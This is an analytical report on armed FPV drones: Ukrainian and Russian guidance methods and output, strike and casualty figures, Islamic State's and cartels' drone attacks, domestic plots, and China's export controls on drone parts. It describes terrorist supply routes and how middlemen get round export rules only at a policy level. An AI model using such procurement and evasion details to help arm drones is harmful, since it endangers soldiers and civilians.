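A jammer transmits noise on a drone's frequencies, so the drone cannot pick out the pilot's commands or the pilot loses the video feed. OSW cites estimates that jamming neutralized up to 75% of all drones on both sides in 2024. Moving to a new frequency helps until the enemy captures a drone, finds the frequency and adjusts its jammers. Ukrainian and Russian engineers have therefore worked on two ways to fly drones without a radio link for some or all of the flight.

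Some FPV drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds from a spool on the drone and carries commands and video as light. Radio noise cannot interfere with the signal, and the picture stays sharp when the drone flies behind a hill or into a building. The cable and spool make the drone heavier, more expensive and less agile, and reduce the load it can carry. According to OSW, the Ukrainian army had such drones in 2023 but dropped them in favour of AI guidance. Russia fielded its own in summer 2024, and their mass use from early 2025 helped it push Ukrainian forces out of the Kursk region. Ukraine did not begin delivering new ones to its army until April 2025. By mid-2025, Ukrainian officials said Russian FPVs, particularly fibre-optic ones, threatened every road into Pokrovsk and two neighbouring towns, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations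 are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction*.

The other is terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target and software follows it in the camera image, steering the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst. OSW wrote in October 2025 that this was not yet reliable enough for wide use, partly because the video was too poor for the software to recognize targets. The drones used the low-delay, low-quality video that had suited racers.

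Volunteers in Russia worked in similar ways. The Sudoplatov group assembled FPVs and trained pilots. Ushkuynik, a developer in Veliky Novgorod with roots in the volunteer movement, made a fibre-optic drone that Russian troops used in the Kursk region. In 2023, Escadrone's founder thought Russia was about three months behind Ukraine in technology but had more multimillionaires paying for advanced drones. Oleksandr Kamyshin, an adviser to Zelensky, told Beardsley in 2025 that Russia was usually several months behind but could produce much more.

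Estimates of Russia's output vary even more than those of Ukraine's. The Institute for the Study of War estimates that Russia made about 2 million FPVs in 2025 and Ukraine nearly 3 million. But Ukraine's General Staff, cited by RBC-Ukraine, said Russia planned to make over 7 million in 2026, 3 million more than the year before. That implies Russia made more than 4 million in 2025.

### How often FPVs hit, and how many casualties they cause

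OSW reports that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, but also that 60–80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target. These figures are compatible because a hit may only damage a vehicle, and because the hit rate depends on which flights are counted. If jamming stops 75 of 100 drones and 70% of the other 25 hit something, the hit rate is 70% for the drones that got through but about 18% for all those launched. Small Wars Journal (2026) finds that FPVs struggle to be reliably effective and that the data are too fragmentary for firm conclusions.

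The official strike count allows another rough check. The Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026) reported that Ukrainian FPVs and bomber drones made 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025. That is about 27 strikes for every 100 of the 3 million FPVs delivered. The rate for FPVs alone must be lower, since bomber drones, which can return and fly again, made some of the strikes, but the count also leaves out any hit that nobody filmed.

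Adding more drones seems to have brought diminishing returns. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Over 800,000 Russian Military Targets* (2026) gives a strike count for 2026 up to 22 June that nearly equals the count for all of 2025, so the rate of hits had roughly doubled, while deliveries had grown 3.7 times. If the two strike counts are comparable, hits per drone delivered fell by nearly half, although some of the new drones may have been in storage or intended for other jobs, such as intercepting Russian drones.

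In most estimates, drones cause the majority of casualties. OSW attributes 70–80% of Russian casualties to drones of all kinds, and the Kyiv Independent (2026) gives about 80% for all battlefield casualties. The National Security and Defense Council attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPVs alone. The Australian Army Research Centre credits small drones with 60–70% of the Russian systems damaged or destroyed.

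This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the numbers may go back to the same Ukrainian units. CSIS warns in *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* that much of the data comes from drone units, which are always looking for resources. Drones also film their own attacks, while artillery shells do not, and when a drone finds the target for a gun, either could get the credit. Drones probably do cause most casualties, but whether their share is 60% or 80% is much less certain. The share of casualties also doesn't measure everything an army needs to do, since, as CSIS points out, a drone cannot replace a soldier in holding ground.

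FPVs have also killed civilians. Russian pilots have hit clearly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari", and a United Nations inquiry found that it amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Institute for the Study of War notes that FPV pilots can see exactly what they are about to hit, which should make it easier to spare civilians. It finds that Russian forces hit clearly civilian targets significantly more than Ukrainian forces do, although both have similar numbers of FPVs. The difference must therefore come mainly from how commanders and pilots choose to use them.

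### Operation Spider Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked air bases hundreds of miles inside Russia with small drones that trucks had carried close to the bases. The drones used ArduPilot, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. Chris Anderson, the founder of DIY Drones, responded to the footage on LinkedIn: "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy."

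ArduPilot can fly an aircraft by itself, so a remote operator can cope with a slow or unreliable connection. OSW thinks the SBU probably also used AI guidance for part of the operation.

The damage from the raid is disputed. 404 Media wrote that it wiped out a third of Russia's strategic long-range bombers. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. A few days later, American officials told Reuters that as many as 20 had been hit and about 10 destroyed. Some of the gap comes from counting damaged aircraft as losses. Losing even ten would be serious, because Russia no longer builds most of these types.

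ArduPilot probably saved the SBU development work, but the raid did not depend on it, because other autopilots, including the open-source PX4, can do much the same job. Getting the drones to the bases unnoticed was harder, and the SBU said the operation took more than a year to prepare.

### What drove the growth

FPV drones were available as weapons so quickly in 2022 because hobbyists had already published a working design that a barista could learn to build, and pilots already knew how to fly it. Volunteers then showed sceptical commanders videos of burning tanks before the state had placed any large orders. The work of hobbyists and volunteers explains the first year or so much better than it explains the millions of drones that followed.

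Production grew mainly because soldiers needed a substitute for scarce artillery shells and the state paid for it. No charity could have paid for enough FPVs. At $500 each, the 3 million delivered in 2025 would cost $1.5 billion, and both Escadrone and Klyn Drones had noticed donations falling before 2025. In 2024 the government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones worth 114 billion hryvnias, OSW reports, nearly three times the whole drone budget of 2023. Zelensky said the United States had paid for 30% of 2024 production and European countries for another 30%.

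Zelensky also said in June 2025 that Ukraine could make about 8 million unmanned systems a year but could not afford to, the defence publisher Janes reported. Deliveries jumped in 2026, as would be expected if more money had removed that limit. The ministry credited the increase to support from international partners and the growth of Ukrainian industry.

The labour required supports the same conclusion. To build 3 million drones a year at Social Drone's rate, Ukraine would need 82 such groups with almost 100,000 volunteers. Tricky Drones, a small workshop, made far more drones per person, but by then it was on the defence ministry's list of suppliers and looked more like a small manufacturer than a hobby group.

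FPV drones were cheap enough to use once because Chinese factories mass-produced their motors and electronics. In late 2023, the large producer TAF Drones got 90% of its supplies from China or Taiwan. The availability of these parts explains how Ukraine and Russia could expand production so fast, but hardly why they wanted to, since the parts were on sale almost everywhere and most countries did not build millions of armed drones.

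Without the wartime volunteers, the Ukrainian army would probably still have adopted FPVs, but later. Soldiers were experimenting on their own, and Russian success with FPVs would eventually have forced the army to adopt them. The delay might have been several months to a year, during which Ukraine was short of shells and had little to replace them with.

Without the hobby that came before the war, the delay would have been longer and the first weapons much more expensive. Someone, probably arms companies, would have had to develop the firmware and radio links and train pilots from scratch. Those companies' existing products give some idea of the price. Escadrone's founder put Russia's Lancet, a factory-built attack drone, at $40,000, which would buy 80 FPVs at $500. Cheaper designs would surely have followed under the pressure of the war, since the SBU and both armies had the money and engineers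 to create them. The hobbyists' main contribution to an army was probably to save it a few years and a great deal of money, and Russia benefited too.

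## The spread of hobby drones to armed groups and lone attackers

In October 2016, Islamic State killed two Kurdish soldiers with a bomb hidden in a drone, nearly six years before a Ukrainian soldier flew an armed racing drone into a hut. By the following spring, the group was dropping explosives from small drones at least 60 times a month, and no state had equipped it to do so. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reconstructs how the group did this.

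### Islamic State around Mosul

Most of the drones that dropped explosives were ordinary camera quadcopters, which the group bought ready to fly and modified with cheap parts. It also built fixed-wing aircraft from wood or bought airframes. The bombing therefore depended more on manufacturers than on the hobbyists who wrote firmware for racing drones.

Rassler counts at least 16 companies in at least seven countries that sold the group drones or components. Some of the buying went through two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, who ran small technology companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. Between October 2014 and August 2015 they ordered drone, rocket and counter-surveillance components from at least nine American and Canadian companies, which presumably took them for an ordinary small electronics firm. They usually paid through PayPal.

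In December 2015 an American-led coalition strike killed Sujan in Syria, and within days police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested people connected with the companies. Islamic State's drone bombing campaign still peaked more than a year later. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, examined nine of the group's quadcopters and found that they came through different firms. Islamic State evidently had several supply routes, so closing one may have delayed the group but did not stop it.

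Islamic State ran its drone operations bureaucratically. Documents from Mosul include a four-page form on which pilots ticked off checks before and after each flight and recorded the type of mission. Fighters were already filling in these forms in 2015, so the campaign followed at least a year of preparation. The group also controlled cities with factories, had captured explosives, and ran workshops that made rockets and mortars to common specifications.

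At the peak, in spring 2017, the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, said that about 70 drones nearly halted the Iraqi offensive on one day. The bombings killed few people. Military officials put the total at more than a dozen, while even the lower rate would mean 180 attacks in three months. The number of injured is much less certain. Rassler writes of dozens, but a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten a day. By September, after the group had lost Mosul, reported sightings of its drones had fallen to seven that month.

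### Attacks by armed groups since then

*On the Horizon* (Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, 2025) describes the years from 2018 to 2024 as a plateau. Many groups copied Islamic State's methods but few went beyond them, and the clearest exception, the Houthi movement in Yemen, had help from Iran. The number of users kept growing. ACLED, a non-profit that records conflict events worldwide, counts 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). About one in eight of them (58) did so for the first time in 2025, so the latest growth in attacks may come more from existing users flying more often than from new groups.

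More than 90% of non-state drone attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). Totals elsewhere are smaller but have risen quickly. *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026) quotes ACLED's figures for the region, and the Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives both ACLED's and the defence ministry's counts for Colombia. For Africa, *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) and ADF, a military magazine, provide counts.

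| Region | Period | Attacks or incidents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 2018–2024 | Under 190 | Amaya |
| Latin America | January 2025 to 21 August 2026 | Over 480 | Amaya |
| Colombia | 2024 | 38 (ACLED) or 61 (ministry) | The Guardian |
| Colombia | 2025 | 149 (ACLED) or 333 (ministry) | The Guardian |
| Sahel and nearby countries | September 2023 to 3 July 2026 | 245 | Lyammouri and Milnes |
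| Africa | 2025 | Nearly 60 | ADF Magazine |

In Latin America, drone attacks rose from about two a month before 2025 to about 24 a month since. Organized crime expert Paddy Ginn told Amaya that Mexican cartels had been attacking with drones for at least five or six years and that criminal groups had moved from experimenting with drones to using them routinely. Colombia has since overtaken Mexico in the number of attacks, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026). Drone attacks there spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Most of the attacks targeted police, soldiers or rival groups, but those affecting civilians also rose sharply.

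Colombia's defence ministry recorded no attacks in 2023, but the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) found that armed groups in Colombia had been putting explosives on drones since 2019. Some early attacks must have gone uncounted, so the rise looks steeper than it probably was. Even between 2024 and 2025, when attacks were certainly being counted, they rose nearly fourfold by ACLED's figures and more than fivefold by the ministry's.

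The two African counts are hard to reconcile. ADF Magazine says 2025's total was nearly triple the previous year's, which implies about 20 attacks in 2024. For the counts to agree, most of Lyammouri and Milnes's 245 incidents would have to fall in the first half of 2026. More likely, the counts use different definitions or sources. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) cites an ACLED figure linking a single group, JNIM, to more than 100 cases in three years. This figure supports the higher count.

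JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, made the first recorded drone strike by an armed group in the Sahel in September 2023 and has made the most since. Lyammouri and Milnes find that JNIM has shown no new capability for over a year and prefers reusable drones. The Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg separatist group in Mali, attacks less often but with more skill. In March 2026 it used 18 pilots and about 25 drones to attack a military camp at Gao, but satellite images showed no major damage.

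Lyammouri and Milnes use Ukrainian training data to estimate that the Gao attack took 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones, or about 480 hours and ten drones per pilot. The estimate comes from a model that adjusts for heat, dust and many other factors, so it is only a rough guide. They conclude that a shortage of drones is the main limit on these groups, which have demonstrated every advanced tactic but can't repeat any of them in volume. To do that, they would need an industry or a state sponsor.

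In Myanmar, resistance groups fighting the military government adapted commercial drones and built their own fixed-wing ones. The army now uses drones too. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) recorded 15 drone strikes between 12 and 25 February 2026, 13 of them by the army, which killed eight civilians in those strikes. Two weeks is a short sample, but it suggests the resistance has lost any advantage it gained by adopting drones early.

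### Parts, published know-how and trained people

Armed groups get drone capabilities by buying parts, learning from published material, and recruiting or borrowing people who already have the skill. Buying parts matters in all these cases, and even a poor rebel group can afford an FPV drone.

In *How open knowledge in cyberspace fuels drone weaponization*, published in 2026 by the UN crime research institute UNICRI, Costa notes that videos of people arming drones are on mainstream sites such as YouTube. A former combatant with over a million subscribers has posted a popular one there. She argues that such videos, along with war games and footage of real strikes, make armed drones seem normal to young people. Her opening example is an American teenager who filmed his home-made drones carrying a handgun and later a flamethrower. A university expelled him after allegations that he had threatened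 to shoot people.

This shows that the material is easy to find and that many people enjoy watching it. Costa doesn't trace any attack to a tutorial, and the teenager did not carry out an attack. She also cites the 80,000 members of DIY Drones, the site where ArduPilot began, but membership of a model aircraft forum is very weak evidence about violence. Better evidence comes from Islamic State, which spread its methods through propaganda videos and used the messaging service Telegram to ask engineers for advice.

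Costa wants technology companies to moderate weapons content more strictly, and schools and universities to teach the ethics of such work. Moderation could remove a video about arming a drone, but it could hardly remove lessons on building and flying one, because hobbyists need them too.

A group's need for trained people depends on the drone. Islamic State and JNIM could do a lot with store-bought camera drones and some practice, but a group that wants to fly first-person-view (FPV) drones can avoid hundreds of hours of practice by hiring a pilot.

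### Veterans of the war in Ukraine

In February 2025, three American military officers warned about soldiers who learn drone skills in war in *The Coming Wave of Wartime Drone Expertise*, an article for the website War on the Rocks (Mills, Tenbusch and Phillips-Levine, 2025). They argue that Russia and Ukraine will have to send many soldiers home when their war ends, including thousands or tens of thousands who know how to design, build and use armed drones. They expect most to return to ordinary life, but some to look for work that uses their experience, and they argue that criminals and terrorists have the most to gain from hiring them.

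The officers recommend more counter-drone equipment for the police as well as the military. They also want Western defence companies to hire Ukrainian veterans before anyone else does, as the United States recruited German rocket scientists after 1945 and helped find jobs for Soviet nuclear scientists.

Ukrainian intelligence sent about 20 experienced operators and 150 FPV drones to Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham in late 2024, according to reports cited by Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage. The Islamist group overthrew the Syrian government soon afterwards. If the reports are right, skilled people reached the group by a different route from the one the article describes. A state deliberately sent serving personnel, and no hiring scheme for veterans would have prevented that.

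The closest match to the prediction comes from Mexico. In September 2026, Unomasuno's *Cárteles mexicanos entrenan drones con veteranos colombianos de la guerra en Ucrania* summarized a Washington Post investigation based on accounts from an American official and others with direct knowledge. The investigation found that cartels were using large payments and threats to make Colombians returning from the war in Ukraine fly drones for them. Because these Colombians were foreign volunteers, they could go home while the war continued, and defence industry jobs for Ukrainian veterans would not help them.

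Cartel members may also have gone to the war in Ukraine to learn. *Fiber-optic drones and cartel members at the front* (Rodríguez, 2026) describes a 25-second video, released by Al Jazeera, of Latin American fighters said to be on the Ukrainian side. One says that he belongs to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel and that the man filming belonged to a faction of the Sinaloa Cartel. People quickly questioned whether the video was authentic, and Mexico's president said the government would investigate. One man's claim on camera is weak evidence, but the authorities have also seized drone technology in Sinaloa similar to that used in Ukraine.

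The officers were therefore right about the demand for veterans, but nobody has published a count of those hired. Veterans cannot explain how the spread began, because Mexican cartels were using armed drones by 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Cartels can also recruit at home. Mills and colleagues mention one that hired a member of Mexico's national guard who had overseen its drone programme.

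### Plots in countries at peace

Paterson and Khalil (2026) examine domestic extremists in *The ungoverned sky*, which they wrote for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, with funding from the Australian Federal Police. They write that the number of violent plots involving drones has "increased sharply over the past five years", but give no total or yearly figures, so readers cannot check the size of the increase.

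Paterson and Khalil describe nine cases since 2011 in which someone away from a battlefield planned, prepared or attempted to use a drone as a weapon. Attackers launched drones carrying explosives in two of these cases, targeting Venezuela's president in 2018 and Iraq's prime minister in 2021. Both men survived. Paterson and Khalil do not say how far a 2020 attempt on a Pennsylvania power station got.

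The authorities stopped the other six, including all five since 2023. Those five cases involved a British student building drones for Islamic State, two American plots in 2024 against a Pride parade and a power station, a plot against Belgian politicians in October 2025, and a plot in Queensland a month later that led to seven arrests. By Paterson and Khalil's account, none of the plotters had fought in Ukraine.

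Most known plots are ones that police discovered, so a rise in their number may partly reflect closer attention to drones. The absence of a successful attack is more reliable evidence, because a drone bombing in a Western city would be hard to miss.

### Why access has led to few attacks

Mills and colleagues report that Americans had registered more than 1.5 million drones by 2020, and the lightest models did not need registration. Two American plots in 2024 is a very small number by comparison. The simplest explanation is that hardly any drone owners want to kill anyone. Those who do usually choose familiar weapons, as Cronin concedes terrorists in general do. The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used a drone only to observe his targets beforehand.

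A would-be attacker also needs a weapon for the drone to carry. Islamic State had captured munitions and factories, but in a peaceful country, buying or making explosives is illegal and dangerous, and leaves evidence that police can find. In the Queensland case, they found 20 kilograms of explosive material.

Skill is harder to acquire without an organization. RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017) argued at the height of Islamic State's campaign that the group might not be able to do elsewhere what it could do in its own territory, because it had long struggled to project its abilities abroad. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that about 54 people supported the 18 pilots at Gao. A lone attacker has to buy, build and fly the drone without help, and has nowhere to practise unobserved.

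Policing clearly stopped some plots, but its overall effect is impossible to measure because nobody knows how many people gave up for fear of arrest or would have failed anyway.

The lack of an armed organization is probably the most important of these obstacles. Drones are easy to buy in both Australia and Colombia, but Colombia has large armed groups with explosives, territory and enemies they fight every week. Brazil is at peace, but the Comando Vermelho gang used a drone to drop a bomb on security forces during a police raid in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025.

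Paterson and Khalil are more pessimistic, arguing that domestic extremists already have the intent, capability and opportunity, and that past failures do not show the limit of what they might do. The second point is fair, but their own list of plots casts doubt on the first, because the plotters often had the intent but seldom got as far as flying an armed drone. A single experienced pilot with access to military explosives could change that by overcoming two of the main obstacles, so cartels' recruitment of veterans is more worrying than a further fall in drone prices.

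## China's export controls on drones and parts

A workshop in Kyiv or an armed group in Mali can copy drone firmware for free, but it has to keep buying motors and batteries, most of which come from China. This makes China's government better placed than any other to restrict cheap drones. China has tightened its export rules since 2023. Its largest drone maker had already stopped selling to both sides of the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's output of FPV drones still grew to millions a year, partly because the published rules barely restrict the parts used to build them.

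### DJI's halt to sales in 2022

On 26 April 2022, DJI suspended all its business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its legal obligations (DJI, 2022). Both armies were flying its camera drones, and a month earlier Ukraine had asked DJI to ground the ones Russia was using. DJI said that it was not making a statement about any country and that it abhorred the use of its drones to cause harm (Gordon, 2022). A spokesperson would not give Caixin a specific reason for the suspension, but said the review covered laws around the world, including China's Export Control Law (Caixin, 2022).

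The halt was a company's decision, so it involved no licences and bound only DJI. A shop in Warsaw could still sell a Mavic to a Ukrainian volunteer, and a trader in Shenzhen could still send one to Moscow. *中国商務部によるドローン及びその関連品目の輸出規制について* (2023), from CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, collects press reports of what followed. In March 2023 the New York Times found about $12 million of Chinese drones in Russian customs records. They came from 26 manufacturers through 70 exporters, and more than half were DJI's. Politico reported that DJI batteries and cameras had reached Russian distributors through the United Arab Emirates in November and December 2022, well after the halt. DJI replied that it followed export rules strictly and had never marketed its products for use in war. Whatever DJI knew about these sales, middlemen evidently kept its drones available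 to both armies.

### What needed a licence from 2023

China had required licences for some drone exports since 2015. The rules covered drones that had a range of at least 300 kilometres, could carry a spray tank of 20 litres or more, or could fly out of the operator's sight for an hour (or half an hour if they could also cope with strong gusts). The notice on range and spray tanks exempted model aircraft designed only for recreation or competition.

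On 31 July 2023, China's commerce ministry and three other bodies published two further notices, which took effect on 1 September. Announcement 27 covered components and counter-drone equipment (China's Ministry of Commerce, *关于对无人机相关物项实施出口管制的公告*, 2023). Announcement 28 placed temporary controls on complete drones for up to two years. A ministry spokesperson described a "moderate expansion" of the controls and said China had always opposed the military use of civilian drones (People's Daily, *China's commerce ministry clarifies UAV export controls*, 2023).

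The exporter must apply for the licence through the provincial commerce department to the ministry in Beijing. The application includes the contract, a technical description, profiles of the importer and end user, and proof of who will use the goods and for what. Customs officers check the licence before the goods leave. A Ukrainian arms maker that truthfully stated the end use would be asking a government that opposes the military use of civilian drones to approve parts for a weapon.

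A year later the ministry replaced both notices with Announcement 31, which CISTEC (2024) translated and compared with the earlier rules.

| Item | From September 2023 | From September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Engines and motors | Licence above 16 kW of continuous power | Same |
| Radio equipment | Licence if it reaches over 50 km or one station controls more than 10 drones | Same |
| Infrared cameras | Licence if they work between 780 and 30,000 nanometres, or if each pixel covers less than 2.5 milliradians | Licence only if both are true |
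| Heat-tolerant lasers for marking targets | Licence if they have any one of four features | Licence only with all four |
| High-precision motion-sensing units | No licence | Licence |
| Complete drones below the 2015 limits | Licence if they fly out of sight for over 30 minutes, weigh over 7 kg loaded or 4 kg empty, and have one further feature, such as a device for dropping objects | No licence |
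| All other complete drones | Banned if the exporter knows or should know that the use is military, terrorist or for weapons of mass destruction | Same |

The component rules apply only to equipment made specifically for the drones that the 2015 rules define by flight time. Racing drones and the larger versions flown in the war rarely fly for half an hour. Each of their motors produces perhaps one or two kilowatts at full throttle, far below the 16-kilowatt threshold. Even a 30-kilometre hobby flight with ExpressLRS would have been within the radio limit. Flight controllers, batteries, propellers and ordinary video cameras are not on the list.

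DJI's Mavic, which weighs a little under a kilogram, was also outside the licensing rule. The rule covered dropping devices only on much heavier aircraft, although both armies and Islamic State have fitted them to small quadcopters. CISTEC concluded that Announcement 28 was aimed at fairly large drones for business use.

The ban on known military use is much broader. China's general export law lets officials require a licence for unlisted goods that might endanger national security or help terrorists, but the drone notices add military purposes to those grounds and forbid the sale outright. As worded, however, the ban covers only complete drones. A Chinese company may not knowingly sell a finished FPV to a Ukrainian brigade, but the ban does not mention the motors, frame and circuit boards the brigade could use to build the same FPV.

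Even for complete drones, the control depends heavily on what an exporter "should know". One could have sold to the brothers who supplied Islamic State without noticing anything wrong.

### Was 2024 a tightening?

Press reports differed on the direction of the 2024 change. WorldECR's *China imposes new export controls on ‘dual-use’ parts* (2024) described it as new controls, issued after months of American sanctions on Chinese suppliers of drone parts. The official summary, in Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024), also reported that the government was lifting temporary controls on some consumer drones.

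The new notice was looser in most respects. Practically every infrared camera works between 780 and 30,000 nanometres, so the "either" test had required a licence for all of those made for the listed drones. Once both conditions had to be met, cameras with a coarse enough picture no longer needed one. The threshold was 2.5 milliradians per pixel, which is a patch 2.5 metres wide at a distance of one kilometre. With pixels 12 micrometres wide, a common size, any lens with a focal length over 4.8 millimetres gives a finer picture than that, so cameras good enough to find a soldier at long range generally stayed on the list. The one real addition was high-precision motion-sensing units. The cheap phone-type sensors on a hobby flight controller fall well short of the accuracy the rule specifies for heading and tilt.

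Later rules changed the legal framework more than the thresholds. A regulation on all dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) took effect on 1 December 2024 with a single updated control list, according to Thomson Reuters. China also began requiring export licences for germanium in August 2023 and for some rare-earth magnets in April 2025. Those licensing rules were not aimed at drones, though thermal cameras use germanium and motors use magnets.

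In June 2026 the ministry took a different approach and added ten American organizations to its export control list, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones (Thomson Reuters, *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). A list of named buyers can cover parts that no technical threshold would, but an unlisted intermediary can still order them.

### Ukraine's imports after the controls

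Fulco writes in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* that Ukraine relied almost entirely on Chinese components for its military drones in 2022. The best evidence of what has changed since is *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (Kullab, 2026), an Associated Press investigation based on Ukrainian customs data and interviews with a dozen manufacturers. It found that the share of Ukraine's imported drone parts coming directly from China fell from nearly 90% at the beginning of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026.

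The drop in China's recorded share overstates Ukraine's move away from Chinese parts, because many components that customs officers record as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. If half of the 72% recorded as coming from other countries were Chinese, China's real share would be 64%.

The fall in the direct share also does not show how much the quantity changed. The share fell by a factor of 3.2, so if Ukraine's total imports of parts grew by more than that factor over the same period, it bought more directly from China than before. Ukraine's drone output did grow by more than that between 2024 and 2026, although its factories also made more of their own parts. Direct purchases from China may therefore have fallen only modestly, or not at all.

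It is also hard to attribute the fall to the 2023 notices, because the share was still nearly 90% four months after they took effect. Most of the fall came later, as Ukraine expanded its own manufacturing and bought more from Taiwan, Europe and the United States.

The manufacturers nevertheless told Kullab that China's restrictions had caused delays, raised costs and pushed them towards intermediaries in third countries. If the rules leave out most FPV parts, the likeliest explanation is that exporters are being cautious, because they face penalties for misjudging a customer in Ukraine and can easily sell to someone else. Officials may also hold up shipments that no published rule covers. Euromaidan Press' *Brussels let Ukraine spend EU defense funds on Chinese drone components* reports that China has restricted Ukraine's access to engines, flight controllers and batteries, and two of these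 three do not appear in the drone notices.

### Which parts Ukraine could replace

Three years ago, the manufacturer Vyriy relied on China for nearly 90% of the components in its attack drones. Its founder, Oleksii Babenko, now says that 70–80% of them are made in Ukraine. The switch was easier because hobby drone parts share standard mounting sizes and plugs.

Babenko's figure describes where someone assembled the component, however, and a Ukrainian motor may still have Chinese magnets inside it.

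| Part | What Ukraine can do | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Cut and assemble it | Some raw material, such as carbon-fibre sheet |
| Flight controller and other electronics | Design and assemble the boards, at about twice China's cost | Chips |
| Motor | Wind and assemble many of them | Magnets and copper |
| Battery | Assemble packs | The cells inside them |
| Thermal camera | Design and assemble it | Infrared sensors and lenses |

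Frames and circuit boards were the easiest to replace because a small firm can make them with machines it can buy. Magnets, battery cells and infrared sensors need large specialized plants, which are hard to build in a country under missile attack.

Thermal cameras, which let a drone find people at night, are the clearest shortage. Andrii Taganskyi of Odd Systems, a Ukrainian company that develops drone cameras, told Kullab that the company could build a thermal camera entirely from European components. But Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year and Ukraine needs about 4 million. Europe's entire output would cover 15% of that demand, and European buyers already take most of it. Lenses are also a problem because China has plenty of germanium to make them and sells them far more cheaply. Taganskyi said the company's cameras still depend on the 5 percent of their components that come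 from China.

Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, a large drone producer, told Kullab that giving up Chinese parts entirely could make drones up to 60% more expensive and reduce output by roughly as much. At that rate, a $500 drone would cost $800, and a buyer with a fixed budget would get 37.5% fewer drones. A 60% cut in output would therefore mean that suppliers also could not deliver enough parts to customers who could pay for them. Yakovenko's estimate may be high because his company buys Chinese parts and would suffer if it had to stop, but the thermal sensor figures are broadly consistent with it.

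### Russia's access to the same parts

China's notices do not distinguish between Russia and Ukraine. Both are at war, so the ban on known military use should stop sales of complete drones to either army.

The experts Kullab cites say Russia depends on China even more than Ukraine does, partly because Western sanctions keep it out of other markets. A Chinese military analyst quoted by CISTEC in 2023 said about 80% of the components in Russia's Lancet attack drone were Chinese. An evenly enforced ban on parts would therefore probably have hurt Russia more than Ukraine.

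Supplies to Russia seem to have increased instead. In April 2024, seven months after the first notices took effect, American officials said China's sales to Russia had surged and the two countries were working to produce drones together inside Russia, the Macau Daily Times reported. The officials spoke anonymously, and they had an interest in stressing this trade because their government was trying to stop it. But Russia's output of FPV drones also rose into the millions, which would have been very difficult without Chinese motors and electronics.

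President Volodymyr Zelensky described China as "slightly on Russia's side", by which he meant that it was more open to Russian buyers, not that it supplied weapons directly. Nobody has published a comparison of licence decisions or delivery times for Russia and Ukraine, so it is impossible to say how much of Russia's advantage comes from how officials apply the controls. Russia has less reason to worry about being cut off than Ukraine, which has to plan for the possibility that China will favour its enemy.

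### The EU's waiver for Chinese components

The European Union faced this dependence when it began paying for Ukrainian drones. In February 2026 it created a loan of up to €90 billion for Ukraine, €60 billion of it for defence. Ukraine can normally spend the money on drones only if no more than 35% of the value of their components comes from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries such as Norway. A drone with €500 of components could therefore contain up to €175 of Chinese parts.

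Ukraine asked for an exception in its first list of purchases, and the European Commission approved it. Agence Europe explains that such a waiver is possible when equipment is not available at the scale or speed the war requires. The Commission had already defended this flexibility in a statement to the European Parliament, using drones as its main example. The European Commission (2026) noted that Ukraine had built some of its expertise by assembling available components from different suppliers, much as hobbyists did.

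The waiver allows Ukraine to buy certain Chinese components that Europe does not make in sufficient quantity, two people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times. LB.ua's *Ukraine to buy Chinese drone components with EU funds* (2026) summarized the newspaper's report in July. The European Commission's own account of the waiver does not name China. The waiver applies to the first defence tranche of €5.9 billion, all of it for drones. The Commission has since paid out the first €3.9 billion, according to its *Commission disburses €3.9 billion for drones*.

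Vyriy imports 20–30% of the components in its attack drones, so the drones might qualify without a waiver if those parts make up a similar share of the value. A drone with an expensive thermal camera could more easily exceed the 35% limit. The limit gives companies a reason to buy Ukrainian and European parts, and the waiver weakens that incentive so that the army can have more drones now. The waiver was a reasonable choice with Russia attacking every day, but it also means European taxpayers will pay Chinese suppliers whose government could stop the deliveries.

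### How much the controls slowed the two armies

Both armies received far more drones after the controls began than before, so the controls did not cause a severe shortage, though they may have slowed the increase. In Ukraine, lack of money seems to have limited production more than lack of parts, at least until mid-2025.

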